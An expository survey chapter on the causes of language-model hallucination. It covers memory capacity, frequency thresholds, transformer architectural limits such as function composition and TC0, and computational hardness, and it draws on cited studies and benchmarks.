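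Xu and colleagues use birthdays to illustrate how rare facts are, but one correct date in 365 is not rare enough for the formula to hold at low values of $\beta$. With 5 bits per birthday, a model could store half of the birthdays exactly, at 8.5 bits each, and accept no false dates. The limit suits facts with many more alternatives, such as what a stranger had for lunch and where.

### Rules and facts share one memory

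Real training text also contains rules, such as grammar and arithmetic, and these take up memory too. Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts: information about the rules, information about atomic facts (those that the rules don't determine), and excess memorisation. Excess memorisation records which examples happened to be in the training set and adds no knowledge of the world.

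The parts add up to the total, so bits used for one are unavailable to the others. Suppose a model has 6 million bits for a million atomic facts and a set of rules, and uses none for excess memorisation. If the rules take 1 million bits, 5 bits remain for each fact, and a model that recognises every fact must accept at least one false claim in 32. If the rules take 3 million, the minimum rises to one in eight. A model can therefore learn the rules perfectly and generalise well while still accepting some false claims as facts.

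Xu and colleagues tested this competition by training transformers of several sizes on an artificial network of entities. Each fact was a string of three symbols that linked two entities by a relation, and each rule combined two relations into a third. In the same way, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. The first two facts are atomic, and the third is composite because it follows from them by a rule. The training data always contained all the atomic facts, while the share of composite facts varied from 25 to 95 per cent. Small and medium-sized models generally accepted the fewest false atomic claims at an intermediate share, and the share mattered less for larger models. Models of the same size accepted more false claims when the number of rules increased from 16 to 256 and then to 6,400.

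The measure is severe because it lowers the acceptance threshold until the model accepts every true fact, including composite facts outside the training data. One badly learned fact can therefore make the model accept many falsehoods. The experiment also didn't measure how information was divided between rules and facts, so it supports the theory only qualitatively.

### Which facts lose out

When memory is short, rare facts are the obvious ones to drop. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how much frequency matters by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service, SourceVerify, checked the references against databases, and another language model judged whether they were relevant. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece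 of text, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\big(1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S - 5.19\big),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The models had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The formula explains 59.9 per cent of the variation in quality ($R^2 = 0.599$). Model size alone explains 42.1 per cent, and topic frequency adds 17.8 percentage points. Going by the coefficients, making a model ten times larger offsets a roughly 1,600-fold drop in the number of publications on a topic.

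Larger models mainly gained on obscure material. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on that topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and both figures are extrapolations far beyond the size of the models used in the fit.

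The type of error also changed with model size. Llama 3.2 1B mostly filled in a template. For example, eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models more often cited a real paper with the wrong author, year or journal, as one would expect if they had stored its details imprecisely.

Several features of the study make it hard to attribute these errors to capacity. The models were told to give ten references and no comments, so they had little room to abstain. A topic with 32 publications has few right answers, and some of them may be missing from the training data. Larger models are also often trained on more text. The reported uncertainties were calculated as if all 384 combinations of model and topic were independent, which makes the fit look more precise than it is. Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify,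 although the other four authors carried out the validation. The service agreed with human reviewers on 94.4 per cent of ratings in that validation and never passed a fabricated reference as real.

Controlled experiments can rule out missing data as the cause of errors. Guo and Li cite one by Pan and colleagues (2025), who trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. Their largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was about 40 per cent accurate on people who appeared four times in training, and one with 7.2 million parameters was wrong about almost all of them. The models wrote fluent false profiles for these people instead of leaving the details out.

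### Sudden jumps when facts compete with web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that a model can fail to learn a whole set of facts even when it has ample capacity to store them. They trained models of different sizes on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25 per cent of the text or less, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30 per cent. For a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from nearly zero to 80 per cent when the biographies' share of the text increased from 30 to 40 per cent. The jump also appeared in the loss, so it isn't an artefact of counting only exact answers.

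Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the training data, the smaller model was trained for 16 times longer than usual, seeing each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 140 million bits, while the biographies come to some 15 million if they contain about as much information as those of Allen-Zhu and Li.

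This happens because training puts each bit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. Each bit stored about a fact lowers the loss by the same amount, which is proportional to how often the fact comes up. For web text, each extra bit lowers the loss by less as the model learns more. A small model therefore uses all its capacity for web text. In a larger model, an extra bit of web text eventually lowers the loss by less than a bit about the biographies would. Since the biographies are all equally common, they all become worth storing at the same point.

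If the loss on web text falls with capacity $C$ as $C^{-a}$ (plus a constant), the gain from one more bit is proportional to $C^{-a-1}$. A fact is therefore worth storing only if its frequency in the text exceeds a threshold

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{C^{\,a+1}}.$$

Gu and colleagues measured $a \approx 0.283$ on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In an experiment with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.152. Doubling a model's size therefore lowered the threshold by a factor of about 2.2, compared with a predicted 2.4.

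They also looked for the threshold in Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, using questions about entities with known Wikipedia page views. Within each family, the popularity an entity needed for a model to answer reliably about it fell roughly as a power of model size, though the rate differed between families. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the biographies because it relies on page views.

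The threshold applies to each fact separately. Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so they cross their thresholds at different model sizes, and the average over many facts rises gradually. The jumps for individual facts are therefore consistent with the smooth curve that Smith and colleagues fitted.

A model can therefore lack the capacity to store Mia Holdner's birthday in practice without being full. If the date appears too rarely relative to the rest of the training text, training uses the capacity for other information. A larger model would store the date, and a model of the same size might too if its training text mentioned her more often.

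Removing facts from the training data can increase the number that a model learns. Gu and colleagues removed some of the 1.28 million biographies but kept the biographies' total share of the text the same, so each remaining one appeared more often. With a quarter of them left, the 410-million-parameter model correctly answered 23.5 per cent of questions about the full set, compared with nearly none when it trained on all of them. With 56 per cent left, it answered 39.8 per cent. With 62.5 per cent left, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

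## Answers the model's architecture cannot express

Extra storage doesn't help a model whose design prevents it from computing the answer, such as a trigram model asked for someone's birthday. Transformers have far fewer such limits, but some questions still take more consecutive steps than a transformer can carry out before answering.

### No good setting, or a good setting that training missed

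The two situations that Kalai and colleagues call "poor models" need different fixes. If no parameter setting can represent the concept, as when a straight line has to separate the inside of a circle from the outside, the developer has to change or enlarge the architecture. If a good setting exists but training did not reach it, as with the small model of Gu and colleagues that learned almost none of the biographies, changing the data or the training method may be enough.

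The best achievable error of a model family, $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$, is the lowest misclassification rate on the Is-It-Valid test that any parameter setting and threshold can reach. If it is high, the errors come from the architecture. If it is close to zero but the trained model still misclassifies many items, they come from a poor fit.

An experiment can show that $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is low by producing one successful model, but only a proof covering every parameter setting can show that it is high, because an untested model in the family might do better.

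### Wrong half the time with any amount of data

Kalai and colleagues give such a proof for trigram models. It uses two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The model must complete each prompt with either "her mind" or "his mind", and only "her mind" is valid for the first and "his mind" for the second.

A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gives "her mind" the same probability after both prompts. Any classifier that thresholds this probability must accept "her mind" after both prompts or reject it after both, so it gets one of the two labels wrong. The same is true of "his mind". Two of the four test items are therefore mislabeled whatever the parameters and threshold, so $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G) = 1/2$.

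The theorem for multiple choice turns this into a bound on generated errors. If every prompt has exactly one valid response and at least $C$ choices, then

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G).$$

The proof of the bound uses a classifier whose threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so it accepts each response with the probability the model gives it. Valid responses make up half of the test, and the classifier rejects them at the model's error rate, which adds $\mathrm{err}/2$ to the misclassification rate. The other half consists of wrong responses, each picked at random from at least $C-1$ for its prompt. The model's total probability on wrong responses is $\mathrm{err}$, so accepting them adds at most $\mathrm{err}/(2(C-1))$. At least one fixed threshold does no worse than this average, so $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ is at most the sum of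 the two terms. Rearranging gives the bound.

With two choices and $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G) = 1/2$, at least half of the trigram model's outputs are wrong. A direct calculation agrees with this bound. If the model gives "her mind" probability $q$ and "his mind" probability $1-q$, it is wrong with probability $1-q$ after "She" and $q$ after "He", so its average error is one half for every $q$. This doesn't depend on the number of training sentences, so more data can't reduce the error.

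A longer window removes this limit but creates a shortage of data. To use the word "She", the model needs a window that covers all eight words of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>32</sup> possible eight-word contexts, and a model that keeps separate counts for each would have no data on nearly all of them. A transformer doesn't need separate counts, because it can pick out one relevant distant word and ignore the others.

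### Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK

Letter counting is Kalai and colleagues' modern example of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, with some of the answers from Meta AI and Claude as high as 6 and 7. These models receive text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. The token "EEP" doesn't show which letters it stands for, so the model has to learn the spelling of each token from other text.

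DeepSeek-R1 counts letters correctly after spelling the word out, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that it is a better model for the task than V3, "assuming similar training data". DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model but gave R1 extra training in reasoning. The two models therefore differ in their training as well as in the number of steps they write out.

The contrast is good evidence that spelling the word out helps, but it doesn't prove that V3's architecture can't count letters in one pass. In principle, a model could store the number of Ds in each token and add them up, which gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 for DEEPSEEK. No known theorem rules out such a sum for a transformer. The error may therefore have occurred because training missed parameters that would give the right count.

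Kalai and colleagues also consider distribution shift as a cause of counting errors, since questions about letters may be rare in training text. They think a poor model matters more because reasoning models count correctly. But reasoning could also fix a distribution shift if spelled-out words are more common in training text than questions about letter counts.

### The birthday of someone's father

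Answers that require function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another, are a stronger candidate for what the architecture cannot express. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) begins with a published example in which a model gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father, even though the prompt stated that Frédéric's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771. Answering correctly requires applying birthday-of to the result of father-of.

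Peng and colleagues prove that a single attention layer can't do this reliably when the lists of facts are long enough. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For the token that asks the question, one attention head computes

$$y = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}\, V x_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $x_j$ is the list of numbers that represents token $j$, $V$ is a matrix of parameters, and $s_j$ is a relevance score. The score depends only on token $j$ and the token that asks the question. A sentence about Nicolas's birthday doesn't mention Frédéric, so the layer can't single it out from the other birthdays. It would first need the father's name, which it is looking up at the same moment.

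The proof turns this into a problem about three people. Grace has a list of fathers, Faye has a list of $n$ birthdays, and Xavier has the name in the question. Grace and Faye may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Even if Grace tells Xavier who the father is, Faye doesn't know which birthday he needs, so she has to send her whole list. If each entry can take $n$ values, that requires $n\log_2 n$ bits. With a shorter message, two different lists would produce the same message, and Xavier would get some entry wrong for one of them.

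An attention layer would let them get by with less. The sums in the formula split into a part from Faye's tokens and a part from everyone else's, so Faye only has to send her share of each sum. With $H$ heads, $d$ numbers per head and $p$ bits per number, this comes to $H(d+1)p$ bits. A layer that always answered correctly would therefore break the limit on Faye's message whenever

$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n.$$

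If $R$ is the difference between the two sides, the layer's error rate on random functions is at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$.

For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, the left side is 198,144 bits. The limit begins to apply when each list has about 14,400 entries. At about 27,000 entries, the guaranteed minimum error rate is one in six. This minimum never exceeds one in three, though the true error rate may be higher.

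Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Deep Learning*, prove a similar limit for state space models, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size instead of using attention.

### More layers

A second layer gets around the obstacle, because the first can fetch the father's name and the second can use it to look up his birthday. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, generalise this to a chain of $L$ functions, each of which needs the previous result and another part of the question. A fairly small transformer with $L+1$ layers can compute the chain, but one with $L$ layers can't if

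$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt in tokens.

Unlike earlier limits for transformers with several layers, this one doesn't depend on unproven conjectures. Its proof does assume that each token can draw only on tokens before it, as in a standard language model. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, so the layers have to work through them one at a time. A transformer whose tokens can also draw on later ones needs only about $\log L$ layers.

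The inequality holds only for impossibly long prompts. With the dimensions used above, the prompt would need more than 10<sup>84</sup> tokens even for one layer, and more than 10<sup>1,355</sup> for two. The theorem shows that extra width is a very inefficient substitute for an extra layer as prompts grow, but it doesn't rule out a real model answering any question a person could ask it.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

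A transformer has the same number of layers for a ten-word prompt as for one of ten thousand words. It can do more work in parallel on the longer prompt, but not more steps in a row.

Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with a class of circuits called TC<sup>0</sup>. These circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Circuits for longer inputs can be wider, but the number of gates must grow no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. The depth, which is the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence, must stay below a fixed limit.

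Earlier work showed that transformers with limited numerical precision are in TC<sup>0</sup>. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to numbers whose bit count can grow polynomially with the length of the input. Even with this added precision, a fixed-depth transformer can't compute functions outside TC<sup>0</sup>.

TC<sup>0</sup> contains many useful tasks, such as multiplying two numbers or adding up a long list of them, which is the step that letter counting needs. Working out whether a nested logical formula is true probably lies outside it. A short formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is easy to evaluate, and the answer is 1. But deeper nesting requires more steps in a row, because the inner results have to come first. No fixed-depth transformer can evaluate formulas of every length unless TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>, a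 class that contains it. Most theorists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has disproved it.

Peng and colleagues use a similar conjecture, about memory, to argue that transformers can't evaluate arbitrary circuits or solve certain kinds of logic problem at every size. They believe this largely explains why transformers do badly at multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles. The explanation doesn't work for multiplication, because multiplication is in TC<sup>0</sup>. Being in TC<sup>0</sup> doesn't guarantee that a transformer can do multiplication, but the accuracy of about 27 per cent that Zubić and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on products of four-digit and three-digit numbers must have some other cause.

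The TC<sup>0</sup> limit doesn't explain the error about Chopin's father either. That question takes two lookups however long the prompt is, and a fixed number of layers can do a fixed number of lookups. The limit matters only for tasks that need more consecutive steps as the input grows.

### How written steps help

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Each new token passes through all the layers again, so a model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning can carry out a computation 100 times as deep as a single pass. To find the birthday of Chopin's father, the model can first write "His father was Nicolas Chopin", and then it only has to look up Nicolas Chopin's birthday.

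Chen and colleagues show that a small one-layer transformer can compute their chain of $L$ functions if it writes $L$ intermediate steps. They also cite earlier proofs that a transformer with modest precision can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm if it writes enough steps.

Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{n/Hdp}$ written steps to answer some questions that apply one function repeatedly, such as asking for the father of the father of the father of someone. The number of applications in their proof is one-hundredth of that square root, which, with the dimensions used above, reaches one only when the list has about 2 billion entries.

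These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. A model also has to learn which steps to write, and a mistake in an early step usually makes the final answer wrong.

### Two-step questions in practice

Peng and colleagues present composition as a possible root cause of hallucination. Their one-layer theorem gives little support for this, because the models people use have many layers and the Chopin prompt contains two facts, not 14,400. They acknowledge both restrictions and describe their evidence from small prompts as anecdotal. Their proof also covers a question that needs no composition, "where was Einstein born?" after a list of birthplaces, provided that the answer has to appear at the last token. A model with several layers can answer this question by first moving Einstein's name to the last token.

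*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of where composition fails in current models. It tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning switched off, on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" Each question required one to six facts from Wikidata. In one condition, the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains of facts. In another, the models had to rely on memory, and the analysis included a question only if the model answered correctly when asked about each fact separately.

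| Facts combined | From the prompt | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | At least 94% | Not reported in the text |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | At most 12% |
| 6 | 29% (Kimi), chance level (the others) | 2–6% |

The perfect score on two facts from the prompt shows that these architectures can carry out two lookups in one pass, so the errors from memory need a more specific explanation than a general inability to compose. One possible cause is that the layers run in a fixed order. If a model retrieves the director's name in a late layer but stores his birth year in an earlier one, it can't go back to get the year. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often retrieve the intermediate name correctly but fail to use it in their higher layers, which fits this explanation.

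A model can answer wrongly even when the prompt contains all the facts it needs. Detkov and colleagues gave the same three models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of links. The models named a direct neighbour of a given point 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Finding a point two links away is harder here than following a single chain, because each point has about three neighbours and the model also has to rule out points with a direct link.

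Smaller models can fail even on simple chains. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and tested them on prompts of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three said that other people were born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers were right about 50 per cent of the time, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Other architectures didn't reliably beat guessing. The models in *ImplicitHop* answered comparable questions perfectly, so these failures seem to be due more to size or training than to a fixed limit of transformers.

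Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, separate the effects of architecture and training more directly. They used artificial two-step questions whose intermediate entity didn't occur in any two-step training example. A standard transformer and a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers more than once, both answered almost none of them. They then built looped models that convert the intermediate entity back into a token representation before the second pass, much as a written step would. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model could still recall both facts. This architecture clearly had a good parameter setting, but ordinary training moved away from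 it.

*ImplicitHop* doesn't test models with reasoning switched on, so it doesn't show how many of the errors written steps would remove. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) makes this comparison with two older models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on invented facts. The models combined two of these facts with high accuracy when they wrote out the steps, but couldn't do so otherwise. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one in a single pass, which again suggests that how a model learned a fact affects whether it can use it in a chain. Extra internal steps can also help. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), they brought models close to the accuracy of written reasoning on two-step questions.

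### Why a model can't simply store the combinations

Suppose a second register lists every person's father, and a model has stored both registers perfectly. Two facts the model holds then determine the birthday of Mia Holdner's father, so the date isn't an arbitrary fact for this model. If the model can't combine the two facts in one pass, it may still state a false date, even though it would answer correctly if asked for her father's name and then for his birthday.

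The model could answer in one lookup if its training data stated the combination directly, so a correct answer in an experiment doesn't prove that the model did two lookups. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text.

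The number of parameters needed to store every combination grows quickly with each step. *ImplicitHop* uses 30 relations, such as director, father and birth year. If every relation could follow every other, each person would have 30 single facts, 900 two-step combinations and 27,000 three-step ones. At 8.5 bits each and 2 bits per parameter, the single facts for a million people would take about 130 million parameters, the two-step combinations 3.8 billion and the three-step ones 115 billion. Many combinations make no sense, such as the father of a birth year, but the number of sensible ones also multiplies with each step.

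With written steps, the model needs only the single facts and a general method for chaining them. Separately, reasoning can also help it recall a single fact. But if the birthday of Holdner's father never appeared in the training data, the model can name the father correctly in the first step and still have to guess the date in the second.

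## Answers that are too hard to compute or to learn

Writing out more steps lets a model answer questions that it can't answer in one pass through its layers, but only if the number of steps is feasible. For some questions, every known method takes more steps than all the world's computers could perform. Model C can't work out Mia Holdner's birthday for this reason, even though its training data determine the date.

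### Decrypting without the key

Kalai and colleagues prove a bound for a case much like Model C's. Two parties share a secret key $S$. An encryption function $e_S$ turns a message from a set $\mathcal M$ into a ciphertext, and a decryption function $d_S$ turns it back. Each prompt in the training text is "What is the decryption of $h$?", where $h$ is the ciphertext of a message picked uniformly at random, and the response is that message. "I don't know" is also a valid answer.

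In the Is-It-Valid test, half of the items pair a ciphertext with its true message and half pair it with a wrong one. If the cipher is secure, no feasible classifier without the key can tell the two kinds apart much better than chance. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 measures the advantage over chance. A classifier $\beta$-breaks the scheme if

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \le \frac{1-\beta}{2}.$$

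Tossing a coin achieves $\beta = 0$, and a classifier that is always right achieves $\beta = 1$.

Suppose the classifier made from the language model does not $\beta$-break the scheme. Then $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is more than $1-\beta$. Each prompt has two valid responses, the true message and "I don't know", and $|\mathcal M|-1$ wrong ones. Putting these values into Theorem 1 gives what Kalai and colleagues call Observation 2:

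$$\mathrm{err} \ge 1 - \beta - \frac{2}{|\mathcal M| - 1} - \delta.$$

There are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible 128-bit messages, so the third term is about 6 × 10<sup>-39</sup>. If $\beta$ is one in a million, a calibrated model gives a false decryption at least 99.9999 per cent of the time. As with birthdays, the bound does not rule out a model that always abstains, because such a model has a large $\delta$.

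The result depends on the assumption that the model can't break the cipher. Nobody has proved that any practical cipher with a short, reusable key is secure. Cryptographers trust the standard ones because many people have tried to break them and failed.

### Enough data, not enough time

Model C has enough information to determine its cipher's key. Suppose the cipher works on 128-bit messages with a 256-bit key, and decrypting with a wrong key gives a random result. A wrong key then fits a given pair of message and ciphertext with probability 2<sup>-128</sup>. Of the 2<sup>256</sup> keys, about 2<sup>128</sup> wrong ones fit the first pair, about one fits the first two, and almost certainly none fits all three, so three pairs are enough.

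The model also has enough capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, the key would fit in 128 parameters, and even a phone can decrypt quickly with a known key. A small model with the right parameters could write out the steps and answer every question correctly.

The obstacle is finding those parameters. A computer that tested 10<sup>18</sup> keys per second would need about 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all, and training has no known shortcut. Adding more pairs doesn't help, since a model that memorised a trillion of them would have stored the answers for about 3 in 10<sup>27</sup> messages. Adding parameters only lets the model memorise more pairs. Giving the model the 256-bit key helps because training no longer has to find it.

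Model C can't compile a codebook of messages and their ciphertexts because each encrypted row contains a name as well as a date, which makes the set of possible messages too large. If the only messages were the 365 dates, and each date always had the same ciphertext, 365 pairs would make a complete codebook and the model wouldn't need the key.

With unlimited computation, Model C would get the date right, because its training data fully determine the date. Model A still would not be able to work it out, because its training data lack Holdner's row and leave 8.5 bits of uncertainty about the date.

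### Hard to answer and hard to learn

The rule Model C needs is easy to run but infeasible to find. Other questions are hard to answer even for someone who knows the rule. A simple program can find the prime factors of a number by trying one divisor after another. If the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, this takes around 10<sup>300</sup> divisions, and no published method for ordinary computers is fast enough to be practical. Checking a proposed pair of factors, however, takes one multiplication.

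Many problems in scheduling, routing and logic are similar. A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions are quick to check and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. NP-completeness describes only how the time needed for the worst cases grows with size, so small instances are easy and many large ones are too.

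The standard example of a rule that is hard to learn is parity with noise. Someone secretly chooses some of the 1,000 positions in a string of bits. Each training example is a random 1,000-bit string with a label, which should be 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A random tenth of the labels are wrong.

Without noise, each example is a linear equation, and a computer can solve about 1,000 of them by elimination in roughly a billion elementary steps. With noise, 3,000 examples still determine the secret, because the right subset disagrees with about 10 per cent of the labels, while each wrong subset disagrees with about half. Even with 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible subsets, there is practically no chance of mistaking a wrong one for the right one. But elimination no longer works, because combining equations also combines their errors. Solving 1,000 examples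 picked at random would work only if all their labels were right, which happens about once in 6 × 10<sup>45</sup> tries.

The best-known improvement is an algorithm from *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2003), by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman. It takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ for $n$ positions, which is still nearly exponential.

| | Size of the missing piece | Data that determine it | Finding it from the data | Answering once it is known |
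|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, no noise | 1,000 bits | About 1,000 examples | About a billion steps | Easy |
| Parity, 10% noise | 1,000 bits | About 3,000 examples | No feasible method known | Easy |
| Cipher | 256 bits | 3 pairs | No feasible method known | Easy |
| Factoring | None, the rule is known | None needed | Nothing to find | No feasible method known |
| Unseen birthday | 8.5 bits | Only her own row | Impossible without that row | Easy |

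This gap between data and computation can also arise in learning to avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite an algorithm by Hanneke and colleagues (2018) that trains a language model to make as few false statements as possible by asking a judge, such as a person, whether its outputs are valid. The algorithm needs a reasonable amount of data but too much computation to be practical. This doesn't prove that every such algorithm must be slow.

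### Tests on hard problems

Kalai and colleagues call their encryption example stylised and cite two benchmarks with more natural examples. NPHardEval, by Fan and colleagues (2024), covers tasks from polynomial-time problems to NP-hard ones (those at least as hard as the NP-complete problems). *GraphArena* (2024) tested ten models on four polynomial-time and six NP-complete tasks about networks. On NP-complete tasks with large networks, every model was right less than 10 per cent of the time.

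Newer models did better but still failed often. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) gives GraphArena results for DeepSeek-V3, which solved 37 per cent of the small travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest round trip) and 2 per cent of the large ones. On large networks, it found the largest set of points with no links between them 30 per cent of the time. Llama-GT, another language model, did so 90 per cent of the time, so computational hardness can't explain DeepSeek-V3's errors on that task.

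The same doubt applies to most benchmarks of this sort. To grade answers to an optimisation problem, benchmark designers generally have to compute the right answer first, which limits them to instances that someone can feasibly solve. Factoring and decryption are exceptions, because a designer can choose the answer first and construct the problem from it.

Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of computational complexity in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026). They built twelve pairs of problems, each with an NP-complete version and a polynomial-time version that differs in one structural detail, such as whether a network must be coloured with three colours or two. A separate AI model disguised the problems as practical tasks, and twelve models then wrote a Python program for each task.

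On average, the programs solved 35.4 per cent of the NP-complete problems and 63.8 per cent of the polynomial-time ones. Every model did worse on the NP-complete problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest averages on both kinds, 68.4 and 94.4 per cent. It solved every two-colouring problem but only 52.4 per cent of the three-colouring ones.

This seems to be less an effect of computational hardness than of the models' frequent failure to write the more careful programs that NP-complete problems need. The test cases were solvable, since the designers' own solvers had computed the answers. In a separate check, giving the programs ten times as long to run raised accuracy on NP-complete problems only from 28.5 to 31.9 per cent. Runtime errors were the most common type of failure on these problems, at 44.1 per cent, and nearly half of those came from malformed or incomplete code. Disguising the problems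 lowered accuracy more on the polynomial-time problems (29.6 points) than on the NP-complete ones (19.5 points). For edge colouring, Gemini 3.8 Flash did better on the NP-complete version than on its easier counterpart (62.7 against 55.4 per cent).

Accuracy also falls as problems grow, even when they are still easy to compute. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that models solved 80 to 90 per cent of 4×4 Sudokus but less than 10 per cent of 9×9 ones, which an ordinary program solves in a fraction of a second. Most of the open models it tested also failed on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, once it had six disks. The six-disk puzzle can be solved in 63 moves by following a simple rule.

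The problem size at which models fail has risen quickly as models have improved, so it is not a fixed barrier. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on 200 problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". On the longest problems, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 40 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect. Training can make a large difference even without a bigger model. In *NP-Engine* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter model on NP-hard problems raised its success rate on a test of them from 29.6 to 93.1 per cent. A second score, the average ratio, also tripled, but only to 46.6.

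Some errors disappear with a modest amount of extra computation. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks such as finding which of two symbols is in the majority. With reasoning off or at its minimum, both models fell to random guessing as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, and it wrote tokens in proportion to the input's size. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, but its accuracy on longer majority questions dropped to about 75 per cent, even though it wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for inputs of 101 items. Because these tasks are easy, the errors are better attributed to the limits of a fixed number of layers.

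### When a wrong solution is a hallucination

A wrong decryption is a hallucination if the model gives it as the true message, because it is false but looks as plausible as any other message to a reader without the key. Wrong prime factors are also hallucinations, although the reader can detect them by multiplying. A program that crashes is a failure but not a hallucination, because it isn't a false statement.

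In optimisation problems, it is less clear which answers count as false. GraphArena uses "hallucination" for infeasible answers, meaning those that break the rules of the task, such as a route along a nonexistent road. By that measure, Llama3-8b hallucinated 78.2 per cent of the time and Gemma-7b 84.0 per cent. When a model gives a valid route that is longer than necessary, it makes a false statement if it claims that no shorter route exists, but not if it offers the route as a reasonable one.

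A false claim of optimality is also harder for a user to detect. Anyone can check that a route visits every city, but no quick general method is known for checking that it is the shortest. A benchmark that counts only infeasible answers as hallucinations leaves out these false claims.

### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

A separate argument uses the theory of computation to show that no model can answer every question correctly. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) assumes that each prompt $s$ has exactly one correct output $f(s)$. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, the model gives an incorrect output for at least one prompt.

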